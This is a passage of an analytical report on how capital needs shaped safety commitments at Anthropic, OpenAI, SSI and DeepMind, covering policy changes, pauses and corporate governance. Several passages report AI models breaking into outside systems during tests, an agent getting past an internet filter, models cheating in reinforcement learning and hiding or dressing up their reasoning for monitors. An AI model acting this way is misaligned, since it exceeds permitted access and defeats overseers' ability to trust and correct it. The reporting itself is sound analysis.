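The ruling against Anthropic supports the company's account of its conduct. The majority rejected the retaliation claim because it believed the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the department considered essential. If that is right, Anthropic lost the business because it kept its restrictions.

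The cost so far looks modest, since the company's revenue more than doubled in the next quarter. Anthropic could not have known this in February, and it still warns investors of "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that customers may delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts.

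### The promise to pause

Three days before Trump's announcement, Anthropic had dropped the best-known promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy required stricter safeguards once a model's capabilities passed certain thresholds. For example, if a model could significantly help someone with a basic science education build a biological weapon, Anthropic had to protect it with safeguards called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). If the safeguards weren't ready, the company had to find a temporary substitute, withdraw the model or stop training.

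Anthropic described its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last version before the 2026 change, as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept risks "below acceptable levels". The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. The table compares the wording on pausing in four versions. The 2023 wording is as quoted by PC Gamer, and the 2026 clarification is from the policy's online history (Anthropic, 2026).

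| Version | Wording on pausing |
| --- | --- |
| 1.0, September 2023 | The system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures fall behind |
| 2.2, May 2025 | If a model in training becomes too capable, "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard" |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Of its industry-wide recommendations: "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" |
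| 3.1, April 2026 | Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, even if the policy does not require it |

Anthropic's main reason was that pausing while others continued might make the world less safe, because "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) also said that its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, that the federal government had become less interested in regulation, and that some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to build. A report by the research organisation RAND had concluded that security strong enough to stop the most capable states from stealing a model was "currently not possible".

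Nobody has published an estimate of what keeping the promise would have cost. By late 2026, a six-month stall in growth would have cost about $26 billion in sales, and a pause by Anthropic alone could have cost more.

The best alternative explanation is that Anthropic's models were getting close to the expensive thresholds. Two weeks before the change, Anthropic concluded that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, could not yet fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, but said that ruling this out was "increasingly difficult". The new policy removed that threshold and kept only a much higher one, for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress.

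This explanation is only partly convincing. Crossing the lower threshold would not have forced a pause if Anthropic could show in writing that it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing their own goals, and it published a report on sabotage risks for Opus 4.6 anyway. The old policy's costly requirement, protection against theft by foreign governments, applied at the higher threshold. The new policy only recommends this protection for the whole industry. But Anthropic had openly cited difficulty and cost, so critics and defenders mostly disagree about whether those reasons were good enough.

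In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the AI policy research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund make a careful case for the change, which they disliked at first. They thought Anthropic had three options. It could keep the promise and fall behind, keep it but use a footnote that let it lower its safeguards if a competitor crossed a threshold without equivalent ones, or drop it and explain why. They preferred the third, partly because they had never thought a pause likely. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and added regular reports on the overall risk from its models, including some it uses only internally.

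They also see drawbacks. A company that had promised to pause would attract scrutiny from the public and perhaps regulators if it went ahead anyway, but a company that acknowledges a high risk in a report and defends the release will not cause the same alarm. Other developers may now weaken their own policies. Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

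In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic is "basically giving up on hard commitments" and will instead release models whenever it finds its own arguments reasonable. But he credits the company for saying so, because he thinks quietly breaking the promise just before a release would have been much worse.

Many people had thought the promise was binding. Williams and Freund say that Anthropic gave this impression and failed to correct it, and some critics recall employees telling them in person that the policy bound the company. Anthropic therefore benefited from its reputation as a company that would stop, and gave up the promise before it had to stop. This wasn't a breach, because its board was entitled to change the policy. But a promise gives the public little assurance if the company can withdraw it when keeping it is about to become difficult.

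The argument about competitors also doesn't apply to every safety commitment. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could have committed to minimum staffing or spending on its safety goals, or required the board to approve the release of its most capable models. Neither commitment would have depended on what OpenAI did, and both would have cost much less than a pause.

The old policy did require resources from Anthropic while it lasted. In May 2025 the company activated ASL-3 safeguards, including separate models that screen questions and answers for dangerous content. Anthropic had estimated in the policy that ASL-3 security would take the work of 5–10% of employees. But eight days before activating the safeguards, it narrowed the security standard to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders (such as employees with access to the systems that run its models). Anthropic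 called this a minor revision, and it may well have been sensible, but it also made the standard easier to meet just as it came into force.

### Holding back Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it said was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave access only to selected technology companies and other organisations responsible for important software, so that they could fix the flaws before attackers had similar tools. It offered up to $100 million in free use. Two months later, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO*, it still hadn't released the model widely.

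No firm commitment required Anthropic to phase the deployment. The 2025 version of the policy had listed cyberattacks as a danger to watch and mentioned "phased deployments" as a possible response, but version 3.0 removed the references to cyberattacks six weeks before the release. Acting without being required to counts in the company's favour, but it also makes the written policy a poor guide to what the company will do.

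Some observers suspected that Anthropic limited the release because it did not have enough chips to serve a large and expensive model to everyone. It was already short of compute and could not easily meet demand for its existing models. A limited release described as a safety measure would have been a convenient way to ration the new one.

However, Anthropic chose organisations that could repair widely used software and gave some of them free use, which looks more like a security programme than a response to a compute shortage alone. If a shortage were the only reason, it could have sold access to the highest bidders at a very high price. In June it released two successors, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. By then it had arranged more compute and spent two more months on safeguards, so the timing fits both explanations.

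Scarce compute also reduced the revenue Anthropic lost by withholding Mythos. Suppose a group of chips could earn $100 an hour serving Claude Opus or $130 an hour serving Mythos. If customers are already using all the chips for Opus, withholding Mythos costs $30 an hour in lost revenue, rather than the $130 it would cost if the chips sat idle. Nobody outside Anthropic knows the real figures, but the loss can't have been crippling in a quarter when the company's revenue more than doubled.

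### The 2026 pauses and the delayed training run

The Indian Express, citing the prospectus, reports that four Anthropic models got into other organisations' computer systems without permission during cybersecurity exercises lasting between 10 and 34 hours. An outside testing company had left the internet connected despite instructions to disconnect it. In one exercise, an early model working on an impossible task found a stored password, gained administrator access, collected more credentials, changed settings and read someone's personal information.

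Anthropic blamed the faulty setup and said it had found no evidence that the models were deliberately evading oversight. It suspended some cybersecurity tests and some of its riskier training. It said in a post on 31 August that the training pause had lasted several weeks.

The prospectus also disclosed that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of a new frontier model by more than a month to improve its protection against theft first, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026). The old scaling policy might have required this delay, but it was apparently voluntary under the new one. This weakens the claim that Anthropic would no longer delay anything after dropping the promise.

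Anthropic has not said how much the delay cost, although it warns investors that such pauses can postpone revenue and leave it behind competitors. Revenue was growing by 45% a quarter, or about 13% a month. As a rough upper estimate, pushing back all of the company's growth by one month would have cost it nearly $3 billion in sales in the following quarter. The true figure is probably much lower, because customers' use of the existing models kept growing and the company may have made up some of the lost time later.

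Self-interest could explain all of these decisions. Anthropic had spent a fortune training the new model, and a competitor that stole it would get it for free, so a month's delay could be worthwhile even for a company that did not care about safety. The break-ins had exposed Anthropic to lawsuits and regulators, and another one during the same tests would have been much harder to excuse. Suspending the tests also took nothing away from paying customers.

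The pauses still had some value, because better protection against theft keeps a dangerous model away from criminals as well as competitors. But they are little evidence of what Anthropic would do if safety and profit conflicted for longer than a month. Soon after Amodei called for slower progress, the company released Claude Opus 5.5, "seeking to keep pace" with OpenAI's new model, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic opens books on AI’s explosive growth and staggering costs* (2026).

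Anthropic may have made other sacrifices that it prefers not to advertise to shareholders. Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus understates how much the company is willing to give up for safety. If he is right, the public record makes Anthropic look more commercial than it is.

### Staff who think some models are too dangerous

On the day of the listing, 19 November 2026, Amodei made a stronger promise than anything in the current scaling policy. He said Anthropic would pace its training and releases, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe". It would not "bend to either business or political pressure", as quoted by Hindustan Times. He did not make this depend on what competitors did, whereas the policy says that Anthropic can't commit to its strictest recommendations alone.

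Five days later Axios reported that people at Anthropic and OpenAI thought some unreleased models were too dangerous to release. It cited more than two dozen people familiar with internal discussions. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, some insiders believed the problems could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models. Employees were also debating whether the companies should keep future frontier models internal.

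The report described two technical problems. First, reinforcement learning has a model try a task many times and strengthens whatever earns a high score, so a capable model can learn to cheat, including by getting round safety restrictions. Second, developers often check a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intentions, but some of the most advanced models reportedly hid their reasoning or gave explanations designed to satisfy the people checking. If both are true, more training could make a model better at cheating and its cheating harder to detect.

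An Anthropic spokesperson answered that a model isn't safe just because nobody outside the company can use it, and that Anthropic might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us", according to International Business Times UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous*. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reported that the company also pointed to the delayed training run.

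Anthropic's models already write most of the contributions to its code and do much of its research, so a model that hides its reasoning could do serious damage inside the company even if no customer ever used it. If internal use isn't safe, refusing to release the model isn't enough. The company would have to stop using it or stop training its successors, which would cost far more than delaying a product.

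The second part says only what Anthropic might do. "Might" is weaker than what Amodei had promised investors and the public five days earlier.

The Axios report is weak evidence that Anthropic has broken a commitment. The sources were anonymous, and the coverage does not show how many worked at Anthropic or how many of those wanted training to stop. Some feared that executives would put profit before safety, but that fear was about future decisions. The models were also unreleased, which is consistent with caution. A better test will be whether Anthropic releases them, or keeps using them internally, before it can explain how it solved the two problems.

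### What the cases have in common

| Episode | Earlier commitment | What was at stake | What Anthropic did | Best rival explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gulf investment, 2025 | Democracies should set the terms for AI; refusal of Saudi money | Access to "$100B or more" of capital | Sought and took Gulf money | It kept the principle only while this was cheap |
| Pentagon dispute, from September 2025 | Restrictions on military use | $200 million contract, and possibly its cloud partners | Dropped most restrictions, kept two | A feud, and a better reputation with staff and customers |
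| RSP 3.0, February 2026 | Pause if safeguards are inadequate | Sales and position lost in a lone pause | Dropped the promise and published more about risks | Expensive thresholds were close |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | No firm commitment | Unknown sales of a leading model | Restricted access | Too few chips |
| Pauses and delayed training, 2026 | No firm commitment after February | Probably well under $3 billion a quarter | Suspended some tests and training, delayed a new model | Fear of lawsuits and theft |
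| Axios report, November 2026 | Take "as long as is necessary" | Unknown | Said it might slow down or hold back | Too early to judge |

Anthropic has made limited sacrifices for safety several times, giving up a contract, some sales and at least a month of training time. But it has changed its principles when keeping them might have meant losing its place at the frontier. It kept its access to a huge pool of capital, and it no longer promises to stop while its competitors continue.

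The Pentagon dispute fits this pattern least well. For about a week, Anthropic faced a threat to its relationships with the companies that supplied its chips and handled half its sales, and it did not give in. This is the best evidence that some of its commitments can survive a serious threat. However, the two bans restrict what customers may do with Claude, not how fast Anthropic develops it.

The pattern fits two very different accounts of Anthropic. If the company sincerely believes that it can only help from the frontier, it will make sacrifices for safety until it starts to fall behind. An ordinary company with a valuable reputation for caution would stop at roughly the same point. Only a decision to fall behind for the sake of safety could clearly distinguish the two accounts, and Anthropic has disclosed no such decision.

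Outsiders also see an unrepresentative set of cases. Anthropic chooses which pauses to announce, and nobody outside the company knows how often employees proposed one and were overruled. Leaks are biased in the other direction, because people who are satisfied with a decision rarely talk to reporters.

The timing of funding rounds doesn't establish motive either. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in the same month that it raised $30 billion, which looks suspicious, but Holden Karnofsky, who led the policy rewrite, had been pushing for it for about a year. The company also refused the Pentagon's terms that month.

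## How did the need for capital change OpenAI and other mission-led labs?

OpenAI has faced the conflict between its mission and its need for capital longer than Anthropic has. It has changed its legal structure twice since 2015, both times to raise more capital. Safe Superintelligence tried to avoid commercial pressure by not offering any products. DeepMind sold itself to Google to try to avoid fundraising.

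### From donations to capped profits

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits everyone. Elon Musk, one of the founders, donated $38 million. The founders soon wanted far more computing power than that could buy, and they considered many other sources of money, including a cryptocurrency, according to *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026).

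OpenAI's founders, including Musk, decided they needed a for-profit company to raise large sums and hire the best researchers, according to KIOS's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). They disagreed about who would control it. Musk proposed taking a majority stake or making OpenAI part of Tesla, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). The others refused, and Musk left the board in 2018.

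In March 2019, OpenAI announced that it would need "billions of dollars" for compute and staff, and that no existing legal structure suited it (OpenAI, 2019). It created a new one, which it called a "capped-profit" company. Investors could earn up to a fixed multiple of their investment (100 times for the first investors), and anything above that would go to the nonprofit.

TechCrunch calculated that the cap on investors' returns would apply to a $10 million investment only after it had returned $1 billion. If the investor's share of the profits eventually came to $3 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would get $2 billion. Some critics thought a cap this high made OpenAI little different from any other start-up.

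Later investors negotiated their own caps. A forum post, *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*, notes that Sam Altman, the chief executive, said in 2021 that the cap was in the "single digits", apparently for new investments. It also cites press reports that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate, it would be about 2.5 times as high after five years and more than six times as high after ten, so the limit would have loosened even if OpenAI had kept the structure.

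The cap came with other protections. The nonprofit's board controlled the company, and only a minority of directors could own a stake in it. Investors had to sign a statement that OpenAI's charter came before their returns, even if they lost their whole investment. OpenAI also said it would concentrate on research, "not commercial products", and that it hoped to work out how to make money only after building safe AGI.

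OpenAI didn't keep to this last plan for long. Four months later, Microsoft invested $1 billion and became OpenAI's preferred partner for selling its technology. Greg Brockman, a co-founder, told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI was free to refuse to license anything, and that if a licence conflicted with the mission, "we won't do it". Vanian (2019), in *OpenAI Will Need More Capital Than Any Non-Profit Has Ever Raised*, called the $1 billion "petty cash" compared with what OpenAI needed. In June 2020, OpenAI began selling access to its models.

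### The board against the investors and staff

By November 2023 Microsoft had invested $13 billion and owned 49% of OpenAI's for-profit company, but no investor had formal control, according to The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Investors Try to Get Sam Altman Back as CEO*. On 17 November the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it, and Microsoft's executives found out one minute before the public.

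The directors were entitled to dismiss Altman, but they depended on people who could leave. Microsoft, which supplied OpenAI's compute, offered jobs to Altman and Brockman. More than 500 of about 700 employees then signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned, according to *OpenAI's meltdown* (Confino, 2023). *OpenAI investors are pushing for Sam Altman's return* (Mollman, 2023) reported that Microsoft and the investment firms Thrive Capital and Tiger Global were working to get Altman back. He returned four days after the dismissal, and most of the directors who had removed him left.

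Employees also had money at stake. Thrive was about to lead a purchase of their shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and Business Today (2023) relayed a report that the dismissal had put the sale in doubt. An employee with a $2 million stake, for example, could have expected to sell some of it within weeks, and now might have found no buyer. The pending sale gave hundreds of people the same financial reason to want Altman back, though it is hard to say how much this mattered. Altman was also popular, the board gave almost no explanation, and Microsoft's offer made it fairly safe to sign the letter.

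The conflict between safety and profit explains at most part of the crisis at OpenAI. An independent review found that a breakdown in trust, rather than concern about safety, caused Altman's dismissal (Stokel-Walker, *As Anthropic Goes Public*, 2026). Helen Toner, a director who voted to dismiss him, testified in 2026 about "a pattern of behavior" involving his honesty and resistance to oversight (CBS News, *OpenAI chief Sam Altman takes stand in court bout with Elon Musk*, 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported, however, that some directors thought OpenAI's rapid commercial growth violated its charter.

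If anything, this makes the outcome more worrying. A board that can't replace a chief executive it distrusts would probably struggle to stop the release of a very profitable model. But the directors also handled the dismissal badly, and they might have won if they had explained themselves and warned the company's partners.

### Money that depended on restructuring

OpenAI required investors to accept its structure in 2019, but by 2024 investors were requiring it to change that structure. That October OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion, and Reuters reported that the investors could ask for their money back if it did not restructure within two years. In 2025 the Japanese investment company SoftBank made $22.5 billion of investment conditional on the restructuring, according to SiliconANGLE's *Newly completed OpenAI restructuring gives Microsoft $135B stake* (2025).

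A profit cap is unattractive to investors because most of the value of a risky investment comes from the small chance of an enormous success. Suppose an investment has a 10% chance of returning 50 times the money and otherwise returns nothing, so that on average it returns five times the money. If the return is capped at five times the money, the average falls to half the money invested, and a sensible investor would turn it down.

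OpenAI first proposed a restructuring that would have left the nonprofit mainly handing out grants, with little control over the business, as law professor Ellen Aprill explained to Stokel-Walker. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities there, examined the restructuring. The nonprofit kept control, and Taylor (2025) wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* that OpenAI made "several changes" after nearly a year of talks with the attorneys general.

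OpenAI completed the change on 28 October 2025. The for-profit became a public benefit corporation, and the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. The holdings below are from OpenAI's *Our structure* and Microsoft (2025), except that the value of the last holding is calculated from their figures.

| Holder | Stake | Value | Special rights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% | about $130bn | Appoints and removes all directors; may receive more shares after 15 years |
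| Microsoft | about 27% | about $135bn | Can use OpenAI's models and products until 2032 |
| Employees, former employees and other investors | 47% | about $235bn | – |

Without the dilution from recent funding rounds, Microsoft would have held 32.5% of OpenAI. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's compute, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, nearly twice the value of Microsoft's stake. Fortune (2025) reported that the agreement also lifted long-standing restrictions on raising capital.

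The caps disappeared, and all owners now hold ordinary shares. Suppose, for simplicity, that the old caps added up to $1 trillion. If OpenAI eventually earned its owners $1 trillion, the nonprofit would have received nothing under the old structure and would receive $260 billion under the new one. If OpenAI earned them $5 trillion, the nonprofit would receive $1.3 trillion instead of $4 trillion. The nonprofit does better under the new structure as long as total earnings stay below about $1.35 trillion.

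The actual total of the caps is not public, and the example leaves out the extra shares the Foundation would receive if the share price rose more than tenfold over 15 years. Still, the nonprofit gave up most of what it would have received if OpenAI became extremely successful, in exchange for a share of the returns from moderate success. OpenAI had designed the cap for extreme success, when a few investors might otherwise own much of the wealth that AGI produced.

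The Foundation's stake has probably shrunk since then. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion. If all of that went into new shares and the Foundation bought none, its stake fell to about 22%, worth $190 billion. The Foundation can still appoint directors under separate rights that don't depend on the size of its stake.

### Musk's lawsuit

Musk had sued in February 2024, alleging that Altman and Brockman "stole a charity". He wanted as much as $150 billion paid to the nonprofit, both men removed from their posts, and the restructuring undone. On 18 May 2026 a jury in Oakland decided after about 90 minutes that he had sued too late. Its verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed the claims.

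The court therefore never decided whether OpenAI had broken its promises. Two law professors testified that they saw no problem with the for-profit company, and one of them, John Coates of Harvard, said the company had created about $200 billion in value for the nonprofit, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. Musk said he would appeal. The appeal that International Business Times described as under way in July is in a different case, in which Musk's company xAI accuses OpenAI of stealing trade secrets.

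### Did investors always get their way?

OpenAI's history up to 2025 suggests that it usually compromised its principles when it needed money. One exception is that the attorneys general preserved the nonprofit's control while SoftBank's multibillion-dollar investment was pending. OpenAI's conduct in 2026 is a harder test of this pattern.

After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, Axios reported in August. It also put its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, and began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days later. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that "we have to be willing to slow down or withhold further scaling" when confidence in safety is too low, according to *OpenAI hails new era of artificial general intelligence with Astra model release*, an article republished by Formosa Deportiva.

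On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training got past an internet filter and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models, along with tests and any use of them that involved tools, the Press Trust of India reported that month. On 28 September, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had called off the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had strayed outside its instructions in tests. The next day, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

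OpenAI thus held back a finished model during a fundraising campaign and a week after Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5. A company that always put investors first would probably have found a way to release something. But the pauses cost OpenAI less than they might have, because customers could still buy Astra and the money from March meant that the company did not need quick sales to survive. Business customers might also have refused to pay for a model that exceeds its instructions, and after the Hugging Face break-in, another one could have been ruinous.

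OpenAI was reportedly seeking a valuation 64% above its March valuation. Although this was only an asking price, it suggests that investors did not punish the company much for the two pauses. They may even have taken the incidents as proof of how capable its models were. The pauses don't show what OpenAI would do if stopping for a year put its next funding round at risk.

OpenAI's postponed listing is weaker evidence. Altman told Fortune in September that "given everything happening with safety", it was "an ill-advised moment to go public", and he ruled out a listing in 2026 (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*). Garfinkle wondered whether apocalyptic fears were easier to discuss than present concerns, and noted that investors who had put more than $180 billion into OpenAI were still waiting for it to go public.

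OpenAI had been leaning towards a 2027 public listing since June. Advisers had recommended waiting because technology shares were volatile and SpaceX's had fallen after its listing, according to The Decoder's *Altman won't go public for less than $1 trillion* (2026), which relays a New York Times report. Altman reportedly called any valuation below $1 trillion a "nonstarter". In August, finance chief Sarah Friar told staff that OpenAI would be public in 2027, though perhaps sooner if business went well, according to Financial Express' *Sam Altman calls 2026 an ‘ill-advised moment’ for OpenAI IPO, eyes 2027* (2026).

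So safety can't have been the original reason for the delay, but it may have ruled out the earlier date that Friar had left open. By late September OpenAI was asking private investors for money at a valuation well over $1 trillion, so price alone no longer explained the wait. While OpenAI stays private, outsiders also see less of its finances, because it doesn't have to publish accounts as detailed as Anthropic's. In November Reuters' *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026) still described a 2027 listing for OpenAI as possible.

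### Safe Superintelligence and the price of having no customers

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, helped dismiss Altman and then signed the letter demanding that the board resign. In June 2024 he co-founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which promised to keep its work "insulated from short-term commercial pressures". It would release nothing until it had built superintelligence, according to JNS's *Israel-raised pioneer’s Safe Superintelligence startup raises $2b*.

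SSI raised $1 billion in its first months. In 2025 it raised about $2 billion more at a valuation of $30 billion, six times that of the previous September, even though it had about 20 employees and no revenue. In July 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia bought a stake for an undisclosed sum. Singh puts the sum at $5 billion in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, citing The Economist. That would bring SSI's total funding to about $8 billion.

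SSI has avoided taking on customers, but it still needs compute. It said Nvidia's money would let it increase its compute tenfold within 12 months (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*). The company had relied mainly on Google's chips and will now get access to Nvidia's newest ones, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab*. If SSI spends the investment on those chips, the deal is circular financing, and SSI can't answer that criticism by pointing to sales, as Anthropic can.

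The plan to release nothing has also become less certain. In November 2025 Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the plan might change if superintelligence took a long time, and that there was value in letting the public see powerful AI at work. In August 2026 Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* reported that investors were pressing for a product and that a first model might be days away. SSI does not seem to have released anything since, and in October it still described safe superintelligence on its website as its "one goal and one product".

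SSI has kept its promise for more than two years on a much smaller budget than its rivals. It has raised less in total than the $9.86 billion Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. That may be enough if Sutskever is right that a different kind of research can succeed with less compute. Otherwise, SSI will have to raise far more from investors who have yet to see a product and could reasonably ask for one.

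### DeepMind and the limits of a rich parent

DeepMind, founded in London in 2010, met its need for capital by selling itself to Google in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. The founders got Google to promise not to use their technology for military purposes and to set up an ethics board. For most of the next decade, DeepMind could do expensive research without finding customers. In 2019 it lost £477 million, and its parent company wrote off £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debt.

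After selling DeepMind to Google, its founders spent years negotiating for a legal structure like a nonprofit's, because they thought no single company should control very powerful AI. Parmy Olson reported in The Wall Street Journal in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks that year. Google had paid for the research and had little reason to give up control of the results. The founders' best chance to demand independence was before the sale, when they could still have refused or found another buyer.

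A laboratory owned by a larger company does not have to raise its own money, but it depends on the parent's priorities staying the same. Google left DeepMind fairly free until ChatGPT threatened Google's main business. In April 2023, Google responded by merging DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory and putting the combined group to work on Gemini, its competitor to OpenAI's models. In 2024, about 200 DeepMind employees signed a letter objecting to Google's military contracts, according to Time. In February 2025, Google dropped its public pledge not to develop AI for weapons.

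### What a handful of cases can show

OpenAI, SSI, DeepMind and Anthropic all needed more money than donors would give. OpenAI and Anthropic depend on investors and customers, SSI only on investors, and DeepMind on its owner. They also needed very different amounts. OpenAI, with annual costs of $34 billion, would have spent SSI's $8 billion in less than three months, so SSI may be able to do without customers partly because it is small.

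These cases are too few and too closely connected to show how often raising capital undermines a lab's mission. Anthropic's founders and Sutskever had all worked at OpenAI and designed their companies partly in reaction to it. Personal conflicts mattered too, and OpenAI's history might have been quite different if Musk had not wanted control or if the board had trusted Altman. The comparison also omits groups that refused to raise much money, because they never reached the frontier, even if some of them did more for safety.

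But a single case can refute a claim about what always happens. OpenAI's shelved model shows that a company can hold back a product while asking for $30 billion, and SSI shows that investors will sometimes fund research at a company with no sales. OpenAI's board crisis shows that legal control by a nonprofit is not always enough to protect a mission.

The cases also suggest that timing matters. DeepMind's founders asked for independence after they had sold the company, and OpenAI's directors acted when Microsoft already supplied the company's compute and staff were about to sell shares. The attorneys general had more success than either group. They reviewed OpenAI's restructuring before it was complete, while the company still needed it to receive SoftBank's money. Unlike the directors, they also did not depend on OpenAI's staff or investors.

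## Who can make the company put its mission before its shareholders?

Anthropic's founders, unlike DeepMind's, secured their control before the public could buy in. Delaware law lets Anthropic's directors put safety ahead of profit, an independent trust elects most of them, and the seven founders control nearly every other shareholder vote. Ordinary shareholders therefore have very little formal power to make Anthropic take more risks, though it is much less clear that anyone could make the founders take fewer risks.

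### What the law asks of directors

Directors of an ordinary Delaware company must act in its shareholders' interests, and they have the least freedom to consider anything else when the company is for sale. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave Twitter as an example in an Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News. Elon Musk's offer was so far above the valuation by Twitter's advisers that the directors would have breached their duty by refusing it, even if they had thought he was the wrong owner.

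The directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) must balance shareholders' financial interests against the company's stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct materially affects. The law doesn't specify how much weight each should get. A court will accept the directors' decision if they informed themselves, had no conflict of interest, and made a choice that a person of ordinary, sound judgment could approve. Owning shares does not by itself count as a conflict, so Amodei could vote on releasing a model even though his stake was worth about $20 billion at the listing price.

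Suppose a new model would bring in $5 billion a quarter, and tests suggest a 1% chance that it will cause a serious accident. Directors could justify releasing it by saying that customers will benefit and the revenue will pay for safety research, or justify holding it back by saying that 1% is too high. Either decision would probably survive in court, so the duty protects cautious directors from shareholder lawsuits but doesn't require directors to be cautious.

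Only shareholders can sue over how a public benefit corporation (PBC) balances its mission against their interests, and they need a minimum holding. In a private PBC this is 2% of the shares, which would have been worth about $19 billion at Anthropic's May 2026 valuation. In a listed PBC it is 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less, and several shareholders can combine their holdings. At Anthropic's listing price of $83, they would need about 24,000 shares. Going public made it much easier for a fund that cares about safety to sue Anthropic, but hardly improved the fund's chances of winning.

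People who own no shares can't bring such a case, even if Claude has harmed them, although they may have claims under other laws. Anthropic's trust probably can't bring one either, because it holds a single share that it cannot sell.

A PBC's directors must also report to shareholders at least every two years on how they have promoted the public benefit, but the company has wide discretion over how to measure this. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that people in Silicon Valley's "echo chambers" might not ask the right questions about what benefits the public. She thinks "the real test" will come when the public benefit becomes costly. Courts have had little chance to consider this, since the few other listed PBCs, such as the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are much smaller.

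### The founders' vote

Anthropic has five classes of shares, which separate the right to profits from the right to vote. The table is based on its prospectus and on Financial Express' account of the amended version. "General votes" are those put to shareholders as a whole, including the election of directors whom the trust doesn't choose.

| Class | Who holds it | Voting rights | Share in profits |
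| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One vote per share; together 49.9% of general votes | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| F | Founder LLC, a company made up of the seven founders | 50.1% of general votes | No |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes most directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Limited matters only | No |

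Each founder owned barely 2% of Anthropic in September 2026, according to Infobae's *Los fundadores de Anthropic piden quedarse con el 50% del voto* (2026). Without the Class F share, they would have had about a seventh of the votes between them. Each founder, including Amodei, has one vote inside Founder LLC, so four of the seven can normally decide how it uses its 50.1% of the votes.

The Class F share keeps its 50.1% however many new shares Anthropic issues, according to Libnanews's article on the final prospectus. If the founders can't reach a majority, Founder LLC generally splits its vote in the same proportions as the Class A shareholders. Before the listing, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that employees' Class E shares would break ties on "some corporate issues", without specifying which.

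Founder control can end if fewer than three eligible founders remain. After 90 days in a row below three, a further period of 450 days begins, and when it ends Anthropic takes back the Class F share without paying for it. The process takes about 18 months. Founders must keep a minimum number of shares to remain eligible, so if the minimum is high, they could eventually lose their votes by giving away 80% of their wealth as promised.

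Class A shareholders would then decide the general votes, but they still could not replace the board quickly. According to a Reuters report in The Standard, the board would have three groups of directors serving three-year terms, so only about a third would come up for election each year. The trust would keep its right to choose most of the directors.

### The trust and its fourth director

The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), which dates from 2023, has five trustees who have no financial interest in Anthropic and elect their own successors. Anthropic said in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that it wanted directors to have the right incentives when their decisions would "reach far beyond Anthropic".

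The board has seven seats. The trust fills three freely, and shareholders fill another three in a general vote that the founders control. The trust also nominates the seventh director, but it needs the consent of the board's nominating committee to appoint or remove that person. The Associated Press reported that the founders were expected to control this committee.

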